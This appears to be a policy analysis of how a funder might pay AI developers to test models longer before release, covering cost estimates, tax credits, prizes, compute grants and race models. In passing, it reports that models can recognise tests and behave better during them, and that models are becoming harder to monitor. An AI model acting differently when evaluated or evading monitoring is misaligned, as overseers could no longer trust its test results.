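A long training delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone them by a median of 2 to 3 days, roughly 5% to 7% of its length. One likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues inside the company. Amodei acknowledged this but expected it to recover only part of the lost time. The estimate leaves out any security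 benefit from the delay, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News. Still, a funder who paid by the week for training delays could pay for six weeks and postpone dangerous capabilities by only about three days.

Outsiders also cannot check that the delay is as long as Anthropic says. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough for training to begin. The blog accepted that there was some delay, because the prospectus had already disclosed it and a false statement there carries legal risk. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic said in that disclosure that the delay was more than a month and was meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model,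 from theft. If a developer were paid for a delay, it would have a reason to name an early date and then miss it.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but the company was also joining a set of widely followed share indexes that day, which required index funds to buy its shares. The rise is therefore weak evidence for Tech Trenches' interpretation that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost.

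### How much a developer fears losing its lead

The lasting loss, *R*, is the hardest term to estimate, and companies' statements about it do not match their actions. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as the Substack author itbb recounts in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making most slowdowns conditional on the whole industry slowing down too. The prospectus also warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve its AI.

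A developer that really believes this would put *R* far above the table's 3% row. If today's lead decides who reaches self-improving AI first, losing that lead could cost the company most of its future profits. A payment of a few billion dollars would then make little difference, particularly to a company that had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan.

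Yet the same company held back Mythos for about four months and then put off its next training run, both without payment. It may not expect a few months to be decisive, or it may have seen large gains of its own in waiting. Amodei gives a third explanation, that Anthropic has often given up revenue and parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agreed that it sometimes does so, but not always. Formal models of first-mover advantage, the extra market share a company wins by releasing before its rivals, can show when a lead is worth defending, but not how much a particular lead is worth to a particular company.

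### What the delay could be worth to the public

A funder also needs to know the most it should pay. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimated what society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. Average US output per person is about $85,000 a year, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove the risk.

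That assumes the spending works. In Jones's model, people give up part of their income each year for ten years, and at the end of the ten years extinction either happens or does not. His baseline case starts with a 1% risk. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a sum equal to one year's national income (GDP) would remove half of that removable part. As an approximation, spending anything at all is worthwhile only if

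*ξ* × *T* × *W* > 1

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years (not the testing cost above), and *W* is the value, in years of GDP, of the lives the removable risk threatens. Jones values the remaining life of an average American, ten years from now and discounted to today, at about 120 years of income. So *W* is 1% × ½ × 120, or 0.6, and the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were five times less effective, the left side would fall to 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

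In the baseline, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the main assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of all runs, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These results place no value on future generations. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

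Jones does not discuss paying developers to test for longer, but the same value of life can be used to calculate when such a payment would break even. At $10 million for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, cutting the chance that they all die by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion. The four-week payment of $2,556 million would therefore break even if it lowered that chance by about three-quarters of one in a million. If the extra four weeks have a 50% chance of catching a fault, the payment would be worth making for any model with more than about a 1 in 665,000 chance of carrying a fault that would otherwise kill everyone.

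This argument that testing payments are a bargain has weaknesses. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so a funder can justify any price or none by picking a slightly different number. The same calculation would support many other precautions, some of which may reduce the risk more for the same money. The payment also covers only one developer, so if a rival releases a similar model with the same fault, the disaster happens anyway. Delay would also mean more deaths if the model would speed up medical research. Jones notes that his earlier work found fairly large risks worth taking if AI also lowers mortality.

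A benefit can also be large enough to justify the delay but too small to justify the payment, because the developer counts sales that merely move to a competitor as losses. The four-week price includes $1,153 million for these losses, which a funder has to cover.

### Only the developer knows its price

A deal is possible only if the extra testing is worth more to the public than the minimum payment the developer would accept. A funder who values four more weeks of testing at $1 billion can make a deal if the developer's true minimum is $340 million, but not if it is $2.6 billion.

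The funder cannot easily find out which is true. The gap between $340 million and $2.6 billion depends on how much the new model would sell and how many customers would leave during a delay, and the developer's forecasts of both are private. The prospectus gives only company-wide totals and, as Wang and Soni noted, does not disclose spending on safety research. The developer also knows what its first tests found, and so how much it would gain by testing further. In a negotiation, it has a strong incentive to exaggerate its losses and keep quiet about its gains.

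Making the same offer to every developer does not solve this problem. An offer of $500 million for four weeks would attract companies that lose little by waiting, perhaps because a model is behind schedule or has few customers to lose. A company that had already decided to wait would also accept, and the funder would be paying for a delay that was going to happen anyway. The developer with the biggest lead has the most to lose and would probably refuse, though its model may be the one that most needs the extra month. Raising the offer to $2.6 billion might persuade it, but the funder would overpay the company whose delay costs $340 million by more than $2.2 billion.

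The developer may not have a good idea of what a delay would cost it either. Anthropic's quarterly growth went from 144% to 47% within three months, and a company whose sales are that hard to predict can only guess at the cost of a four-week delay. Economists have designed contracts that get sellers to reveal some of their private cost information, but these work best when sellers know their costs.

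## The forms a payment could take

A funder could pay for extra testing time with a lower tax bill, extra sales, a prize, free computing power or cash. These forms differ most in whether they reward a developer for spending money on safety work or for releasing a model later. Most published proposals reward spending, but safety spending is a small part of what a delay costs the developer. In the worked example based on Anthropic's accounts, four more weeks of tests cost $40 million, but the developer needed at least $1,403 million to be no worse off.

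### Tax credits for safety spending

A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on something the government wants to encourage. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo published in March 2025 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a credit worth 25% of developers' spending on AI security research and responsible development. Because Republicans had almost no interest in new AI rules, the group lobbied them to include the credit in that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress has not adopted it.

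To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before and publish its findings, though it could redact sensitive parts. It would also need a public safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses risks and responds to incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish such frameworks, so they would need to do little to meet this condition. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

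Eight areas of research would qualify for the credit, including alignment, protection against attackers, data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration. Pre-release testing could probably count as research into a model's robustness. But a developer could earn the same credit for a privacy study, and none of the conditions concerns when it releases a model.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's longer explanation of the plan, Haykel uses the example of a fictional developer with $1 billion in pre-tax income and $40 million in qualifying spending. Applying the 25% rate gives $10 million, which Haykel calls the "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income. An exemption would be much less generous than a credit. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, the developer would normally owe $210 million. A $10 million credit would cut the bill to $200 million, while exempting $10 million of income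 would cut it only to $207.9 million, a saving of $2.1 million, or about 5% of the qualifying spending. ARI's memo plainly calls for a 25% credit, so the larger saving is probably intended.

Deductions can cause similar confusion. The online post *Tax incentives for AI safety* gives the example of a company that deducts an extra 50% of a safety researcher's salary from its taxable income. On $40 million of spending, the extra deduction would be $20 million, which would save the company $4.2 million at a 21% tax rate. The 50% deduction sounds twice as generous as the 25% credit but is worth less than half as much.

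ARI does not make clear whether the credit would apply to all qualifying spending once a developer passes last year's level, or only to the increase. Haykel applied the rate to the whole $40 million, which suggests the first reading. The table shows how much the credit would differ between the two readings for a developer that spent $40 million last year.

| Spending this year | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase only |
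|---|---|---|
| $40,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $40,000,001 | $10 million | 25 cents |
| $50 million | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $80 million | $20 million | $10 million |

If the credit applies to all spending, a developer that has been spending $40 million a year would receive $10 million for spending one extra dollar. For any increase below about $13.3 million, it would receive more than it added. If it raised its spending by one dollar every year, it would collect about $100 million over the scheme's ten years and spend $55 more in total than if it had stayed at $40 million a year.

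Paying only for the increase removes the jump but weakens the incentive, because this year's spending becomes next year's baseline. A developer that spends an extra dollar earns 25 cents now and loses 25 cents of credit next year. If its spending keeps growing, it gains only from having the money a year early, which is worth about 2 cents at a 10% interest rate. Congress could avoid both problems by fixing the baseline at spending in the years before the credit began. But over time, a fixed baseline would become a less accurate estimate of what the developer would have spent anyway.

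The memo also sets no upper limit on the credit. A House bill for a 30% credit on AI training for workers would cap it at $2,500 per employee a year, according to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*. Without a cap, a credit on all spending could quickly become expensive. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investor newsletter that relied on press reports of the company's audited accounts. If 5% of those costs had qualified, the credit would have been $425 million.

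### Companies that make a loss

OpenAI would probably have received nothing that year from an ordinary tax credit, however much it spent on safety. It had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, and a company with no taxable profit generally owes no income tax for a credit to reduce. The tax exemption in Haykel's example would be worthless to it for the same reason. Google is very profitable and could use the credit in full, so the scheme would favor it over OpenAI.

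Governments often let companies carry unused tax credits forward to years when they make a profit, but the delay makes the credits less valuable. A $10 million credit that a developer can first use in five years is worth about $6.2 million today at a 10% interest rate. A fast-growing company may expect to wait even longer before it owes much tax.

Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers that operate at a loss. With a refundable credit, the Treasury pays the developer in cash for any part of the credit that exceeds its tax bill. A transferable credit lets the developer sell its tax saving to a profitable company. The buyer will pay less than face value, so some of the public money goes to a company that has done no safety work. A refundable credit costs the Treasury the same, but all of the money goes to the developer. For a company without taxable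 profit, it is in effect a grant that covers a quarter of its safety costs.

### Credits that the government can take back

*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and a rule for recapturing tax benefits from developers whose products prove unsafe. The recaptured money would pay for public safety work. The article estimates that AI companies spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that the tax system can make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable, which matters to politicians who fear falling behind China.

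An earlier version of the article gave more detail on what would qualify. In a review of that version, Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, listed adversarial testing, alignment research, staff training and tools for explaining a model's decisions. Adversarial testing is close to the red-teaming that developers do before a release, so this credit would fit pre-release testing better than ARI's. The earlier version also proposed tax surcharges on companies that deployed systems with preventable risks. Narotzki saw measurement as a serious difficulty because there are no widely accepted safety metrics and tax officials may lack the expertise to judge technical claims.

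Recapture gives a developer some reason to be careful about when it releases a model, but the sums are small. Suppose a developer has claimed $10 million and its model has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious fault. It would lose $100,000 to recapture on average. Four more weeks of testing with an even chance of finding the fault would save it an average of $50,000, which is tiny compared with the $1.4 billion the delay would cost.

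A deposit could put more money at stake. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a paper mainly about AI's energy use, includes the idea of a deposit that a developer would get back with interest after a set period if the model had caused no safety problems. Under the same odds, four more weeks of testing would cut the chance of losing the deposit by half a percentage point. Ignoring interest, the deposit would have to be about $280 billion for that reduction alone to justify the delay. Even with the low estimate of lost sales, about $340 million for four weeks, it would have to be $68 billion. A smaller deposit could still make a developer more careful, but it would also give the developer a reason to hide problems until the period ended.

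### Rewards through customers, contracts and awards

Money can also reach a developer through its customers. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes a tax credit for individuals and businesses that subscribe to AI services with a safety certificate. His example is a 10% credit on each token, so a business that spent $100,000 on a certified model would take $10,000 off its tax bill. The developer would gain by winning more customers or charging more.

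A tax credit for a developer's customers could be worth far more to the developer than a credit on its testing bills. At Anthropic's revenue of about $1,304 million a week, a 10% credit on every sale would be worth $130 million a week to Anthropic and its customers together. If Anthropic captured half of that through higher prices and extra sales, it would recover the $1,403 million cost of a four-week delay in about 22 weeks. The actual benefit would be lower because customers outside the United States could not claim an American credit. The credit would cost the Treasury up to $6.8 billion a year for this one developer.

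The credit would encourage a later release only if developers needed more time to earn the certificate. A developer that could pass at once would collect the credit without any extra testing. Arbel wants certifiers to assess properties that buyers do not fully pay for, such as resistance to attacks and safeguards against misuse and deceptive behaviour by the model. He concedes that nobody yet has a full set of criteria, and suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. If all the leading developers passed, none would have a price advantage over the others, though each would still benefit from the subsidy. One advantage over a research credit is that foreign developers would also have to meet the standard if they wanted American customers to get the discount.

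Government purchasing can work in a similar way. Under Arbel's "AI Safety Charter", companies that led on safety would get priority in federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. An agency could use such a preference to buy testing time directly, for example by favouring models that had gone through eight weeks of outside testing. The rule would have to require that testing before the public launch. Otherwise a developer could release the model to everyone else on schedule and sell it to the government eight weeks later.

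Arbel's list also includes recognition, which costs the funder very little. He suggests a public leaderboard of companies that solve safety problems first, and a presidential medal for about three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. His precedent is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which has no cash prize. An analysis put its benefits at about 820 times its costs, but NIST, the US standards agency that runs the award, commissioned that analysis. He also cites workplaces in a federal safety recognition programme, where injury rates are about half the industry average. Safer workplaces are more likely to apply, so the programme may explain only part of the difference.

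Recognition could matter to AI developers because they compete for staff. Arbel argues that a company can't consistently fake its way to the top of a public leaderboard. That is less certain when models can recognise tests and behave better during them. A leaderboard that credits whoever solves a problem first rewards fast safety work, and a company could top it without delaying any model's release.

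### Prizes for reaching a safety target

Economists call grants and tax credits push funding because they pay for research effort, whereas pull funding pays only for results. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), written on behalf of ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, proposed a pull scheme for the European Union. The EU would set a series of milestones for AI models, each with a fixed reward. The first developer to reach a milestone would get the reward, and the others could compete for the next one.

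A milestone could be a certain level of factual accuracy when a user asks for accuracy. The scheme would also measure usefulness, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Testers would try to make each model misbehave, and members of the public would rate its ordinary answers in blind comparisons. Developers might optimise for the measure itself, for example by training a model to avoid certain words while it still gave harmful answers phrased differently.

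Only the developer knows the smallest reward that would make it compete, so the ZEW plan includes a method for finding out. Developers would register for the competition, and the EU would ask a random sample of them for this figure. It would also ask what they would pay for another good, such as AI chips. Each developer would then have to buy the chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward.

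This approach assumes that developers with more expensive plans also value chips more. Suppose one developer needs $100 million and values a chip at $30,000, while developers that need $300 million value one at $40,000. If the first developer claims to need $300 million, it must buy chips at $40,000 and loses $10,000 on each. If a developer asks for too little, it gets its chips cheaply but risks a reward too small to cover its costs.

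The penalty for exaggerating would have to be very large if the payment went to a leading AI developer. If the developer's answer alone set the reward and it was sure to win, it would gain $200 million by lying. To lose the same amount, it would need to buy 20,000 chips for $800 million. Each answer matters less when there are many respondents, but only a handful of companies train leading models. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might collude to raise the rewards or might misunderstand the mechanism.

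The scheme has two further limits as a way to buy testing time. The reward goes to the first developer to meet the standard, which encourages developers to hurry. A funder could avoid this by paying every developer whose model met the standard before release. The proposal also allows for limiting entry to institutions based in the EU, which would shut out the American companies with the most capable models. The scheme was partly meant to build up Europe's AI industry.

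### Grants of computing power

A funder could cover the computing that tests use by providing chips or cloud credit. At the hypothetical price used earlier, a test of 30,000 long runs would cost $9.6 million, which a government or a large foundation could afford.

A grant for test computing may not lead to more testing, because a developer can move computing from one use to another. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company's computing as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. The prospectus also states that demand for that computing has historically exceeded supply. If a developer had planned to spend $40 million on computing for tests and received a $10 million grant, it could spend $30 million of its own money on the tests and the other $10 million on training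 its next model, so the funder would have paid for faster development.

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* presents a formal model of competing developers. In that model, computing subsidies that developers can spend as they like do less for safety than either discounts on the inputs to safety research or subsidies paid only after an outside auditor has approved a developer's spending plans. The result is theoretical and assumes that somebody can tell safety work from other work.

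A funder that grants a developer computing power could only partly check how the developer uses it. Gan notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Because testing consists of running a model, a cloud company could confirm that a developer had not used granted chips for training, but could not easily tell whether it had used them for tests or to serve paying customers. A funder could instead keep control of the chips and let outside evaluators run the tests on them, but the developer would then have to trust the funder to keep its unreleased model secure.

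Gan's own model compares two sources of extra computing for safety research. It starts with a developer using 50% of its computing for research on more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Taking the extra computing from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking it from customers does not. A grant that added to the developer's total computing would be similar to taking it from customers, since it would increase safety research without delaying new capabilities.

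Such a grant could still be useful. In the model, if customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have had during the period of rapid progress, and safety work gets most of its extra computing early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. Both starting risks are assumptions, and the model covers all safety research, not just pre-release testing. Early computing helps more because what researchers learn protects every later AI model, which is an argument for giving grants well before a launch.

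### Direct grants

A funder can also simply give a developer money. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains why the foundation recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years. OpenAI, then a non-profit, had first approached the foundation about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. In return, the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with another board member.

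Open Philanthropy's grant did not require OpenAI to test models. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and said the case for the grant depended on that partnership. It planned informal yearly reviews and a fuller one after three years to assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. It also disclosed close personal ties between Karnofsky and two OpenAI researchers, which a public funder would probably have had to avoid.

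Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, and that the company's real gain was the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. A grant for testing could also serve as an endorsement, since a developer could advertise it as proof of its caution.

It is hard to tell whether the board seat made OpenAI safer. One participant in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but that influence on a board is difficult to prove. A grant for a named model and a set number of weeks would at least give the funder something to check. It would also need to be much larger than $30 million, which OpenAI spent about every eight hours at its 2025 rate.

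### Paying outside testers instead

A fund for outside testers would pay evaluators' salaries and computing bills, and the developer would only have to provide access. The $10 million that ARI's credit would give to one developer equals the official annual budget of the American government's testing centre. If that money went to outside testers instead, it would pay for work that the developer could not count as its own, and it would not add to a rich company's profits.

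Funding the testers would not compensate the developer for waiting. Better-funded testers could find more in the time they had, but the developer would still decide how long that was and how much they could see. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it waited five days for answers that only OpenAI could give. A fund might do more good if it also paid the developer a modest sum for prompt answers and deeper access, which cost far less than a delayed launch.

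Who pays the testers also affects how far the public can trust them. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has promoted in Congress, registered third parties would periodically evaluate developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, developers could pay these evaluators only if the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. A common fund would make that condition easier to meet, because the fund could choose the tester and pay it regardless of its findings. Government money alone would not guarantee independence. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that the American testing centre calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

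A fund could also pay for results. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024), in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, argue that red-teaming needs a clear goal, suitable incentives for everyone involved and standard reporting of results. A fund following this advice could pay one group of testers for each fault they find and another group to confirm those faults. This would reward finding faults quickly but give testers little reason to do the long, careful work of showing that a fault is absent.

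### Which forms reward a later release

The table sorts the forms by what a developer has to do to receive the benefit.

| Form | What earns the benefit | Does it reward a later release? |
|---|---|---|
| Research tax credit | Spending more on safety than last year | No |
| Tax credit with recapture | Spending, then avoiding a serious failure | Very weakly |
| Tax credit for buyers | Earning a safety certificate | Only if the certificate takes extra time |
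| Purchasing preference | Meeting the buyer's conditions | Only if they include testing before public launch |
| Medal or leaderboard | Visible safety achievements | No |
| Milestone prize | Reaching a safety target first | No, it rewards speed |
| Computing grant | Accepting the chips or cloud credit | No |
| Direct grant | Whatever the agreement requires | Only if the agreement sets a testing window |
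| Fund for outside testers | Nothing, as the testers receive the money | No |
| Payment per week of delay | Holding back a finished model | Yes |

None of the proposals described here includes a payment per week of delay. The closest is in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It suggests setting a threshold for when the automation of AI research becomes dangerous. Only if a company crossed that threshold would the government offer incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. These incentives would slow the development of the next model but would not lengthen the tests on a finished one.

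### Whether a credit can compete with the race

Critics of tax credits object that developers would take the money and carry on as before, because the gains from building a more capable model first are much larger than any credit. The $10 million credit in ARI's example equals a little over an hour of Anthropic's revenue. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the White House accord of September 2026, which requires safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because each developer still gains as much as before from moving faster. A credit for safety spending would also leave that gain unchanged.

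Arbel replies that the credit doesn't have to outweigh the whole prize. He compares it with the American tax credit for research on drugs for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, he argues, and that credit changed where they spent the next dollar. In the same way, a credit for AI safety could influence a research director deciding where to assign the next team of engineers or group of chips.

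How much a credit changes a company's decisions depends on what else the company could do with the money. A 25% credit cuts the cost of a dollar of safety work to 75 cents. If a dollar spent on capability research is worth $3 to the company, a safety project must be worth $3 per dollar to compete without the credit, and $2.25 with it. The credit therefore changes the decision only for projects worth between $2.25 and $3 per dollar. Safety projects that mostly benefit outsiders are the ones a public funder most wants to support, but they are worth well under $2.25 per dollar to the company.

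The credit is weaker still when testing takes computing away from customers. At Anthropic's gross margin of 85%, each dollar it spends on serving customers brings in about $6.67. If the company moved a dollar's worth of that computing to tests, it would lose the $6.67 in revenue and receive 25 cents in credit. The average margin may overstate what the last dollar of computing earns, but not by enough to bring the lost revenue down to 25 cents.

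Arbel's reply is stronger for work that competes less directly with sales, such as hiring testers, building harder tests or checking old records for signs of misbehaviour. He also points out that safety teams start with little computing, so a small shift could make a large difference to them. In 2023 OpenAI promised its new safety team 20% of the computing it had secured by then, but according to Arbel the team got only 1% to 2%. The gap leaves much room for improvement, but it also shows that a public promise was not enough to secure the computing.

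## How a payment to one developer changes the race

When a developer accepts a payment for extra safety testing, its rivals will respond to the delay. If the developer spends some of the money on building a stronger model, they may have to respond to that too. Either response could undo part of the benefit of the added testing.

No leading developer has received such a payment, so nobody has observed these responses. Most of the evidence comes from game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own choice. Their models are good at showing which assumptions matter, but the numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

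### When cheaper computing power makes AI less safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked what happens to safety when developers can buy computing power more cheaply. In their game, each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A firm with better performance than its rivals is more likely to win the race, and the winner collects a fixed prize. Spending on safety lowers the chance of a disaster, in which nobody collects the prize and every firm bears a cost. Two equations describe what the spending achieves:

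performance = *B* × (computing power spent on performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (computing power spent on safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how quickly results grow with computing power. If *β* is 0.5, a firm must quadruple its computing power to double its performance. The most important number, *θ*, measures how much harder a stronger system is to make safe. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the firm also spends more on safety.

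Suppose computing power becomes cheaper and a firm doubles both kinds of spending. Its safety changes by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). If *α*, *β* and *θ* are all 0.5, odds of safety of 9 to 1 improve to 10.7 to 1. If *θ* is 1.5 instead, they worsen to 7.6 to 1. The same condition holds in equilibrium when the firms are identical, so cheaper computing power lowers safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and raises it if *θ* is smaller. Jensen and colleagues found this by solving the game numerically for many combinations of values, so the pattern is robust but not mathematically proven.

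The paper had little evidence on the real value of *θ*. It cites 2022 experiments by Bai and colleagues in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. More recently, AISI has found that models are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that safety is getting harder. If that trend holds for safety in general, giving a developer computing power to use as it likes is risky.

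### Which developer to subsidise

In this game, subsidizing the most careful developer can be a mistake when a funder can afford to help only one. The size of the subsidy matters as much as which developer receives it.

A small subsidy lets the recipient improve its performance, and its rival may then cut safety spending to keep up. With a very large subsidy, the rival can no longer compete in practice, so the recipient has little reason to hurry and can use its cheap computing power for safety. As the price the recipient pays for computing power approaches zero, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. A firm that earns more from a better system even without competition will keep spending on performance, and AI developers clearly do earn more from better models.

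Few funders could afford a subsidy of that size. In the examples that compare recipients, the chosen firm pays half price for computing power, and Jensen and colleagues do not count that as very large. Halving Anthropic's price would cost about $35 billion a year at its current commitments. Any realistic testing payment is therefore in the range where a subsidy can do harm.

For subsidies of moderate size, the better recipient depends on how the two firms differ.

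| How the firms differ | Better firm to subsidise |
|---|---|
| One is better at producing performance, and safety gets much harder as performance rises | The more productive firm, though at very high *θ* no subsidy is better still |
| One is better at producing performance, and safety gets little harder or even easier | The less productive firm, if either firm could cause a disaster |
| One wrongly believes that safety is very easy to achieve | The other firm, if only the winner could cause a disaster |
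| One is only somewhat more careful than the other | Often the less careful firm |

The last row reflects how both firms respond to the subsidy. If the careful firm gets it, its careless rival cuts corners on safety to catch up, and the careful firm may not be able to make up for that with its own safety spending. If the careless firm gets it, that firm is under less pressure, and the careful firm still won't sacrifice much safety to compete.

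An experiment with people gives some support to the idea that firms cut corners when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also reacted to their opponent's choice in the previous round. AI companies may behave differently from people playing a game, but this is the kind of behaviour the theory assumes.

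Paying a leading developer to wait uses up some of its lead, whereas a discount on computing power extends it. If rivals catch up during the wait, the race becomes closer, which tends to make it less safe in Jensen and colleagues' game. A developer that has lost its lead may be tempted to shorten the tests on its next model. A funder would therefore need to look at the developer's later releases as well as the one it paid to delay.

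Conditions on the money can reduce these problems. A plain-language summary of the 2023 paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests giving discounts only to developers who pass a safety audit, and a follow-up, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, explains why this helps. If the funder chooses a firm because it looks safe, that firm may become less safe once it has the money. A firm paid only for the level of safety it will reach with the subsidy would lose the payment by becoming less safe. The funder can also make the same offer to every developer instead of guessing which one is careful.

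### More money can raise or lower the risk

The number of competitors matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

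In this game, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms exceeds a critical level. Below that level, firms expect to gain from AGI on balance, while above it they expect to lose but race anyway, because another firm's catastrophe would hurt them whether they took part or not. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, explained that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, since each can spend on safety as well as capability. A plausible reason is that firms that expect to gain from AGI want to protect that gain.

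Paying a few developers is therefore easier to defend than paying many. Dziuda similarly suggested that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The theory doesn't establish whether today's industry has more or fewer developers than the critical number. Counting Chinese developers and the makers of freely downloadable models gives a much larger number than counting only the American leaders.

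### Rewards that speed up careful developers

A reward can also change how fast a careful developer moves. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race that lasts many rounds. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and hold it to a speed of 1, or skips them and moves faster. The first team to finish takes a large prize, but a team that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

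When careless teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

- Above 78%, teams choose precautions without any incentive.
- Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all teams took precautions, but carelessness spreads.
- Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk even for the group as a whole.

Han and colleagues then let careful teams reward each other, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge. The reward raises the recipient's speed and lowers the giver's. It helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. In one of their examples the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3. For a large prize, their formula puts the new threshold at

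1 − (1 + 3 − 1.5) ÷ (3 × 1.5) ≈ 0.44

Teams that give rewards are now more likely to displace careless teams than to be displaced by them when the risk of disaster is above 44%, whereas before the risk had to be above 78%.

Punishment, which slows careless teams down, usually reduced unsafe behaviour more than rewards did. But unlike rewards, strong punishment also discouraged fast work when the risk was low and speed was useful. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, as is usually the case with a new AI model. Rewards between teams rarely lasted, however, because a careful team does best by accepting rewards without giving any, a problem that an outside funder would not have.

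The weak point in the case for testing payments is the game's assumption that careful teams never cause a disaster. Under that assumption, making them faster does no harm. A real developer that tests for an extra month can still release a dangerous model, and if the payment also helps it build the next model sooner, the added speed brings some risk.

### Two developers choosing a release date

Unlike the earlier games, which concern how firms spend their resources, Qi (2026), in the preliminary preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models when firms release, which is the decision a testing payment is meant to change. Two firms each develop one AI model. Quality improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and better models do less harm. The firm that releases first gets more than half of the market, and its rival gets the rest. If they release together,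 they split it equally.

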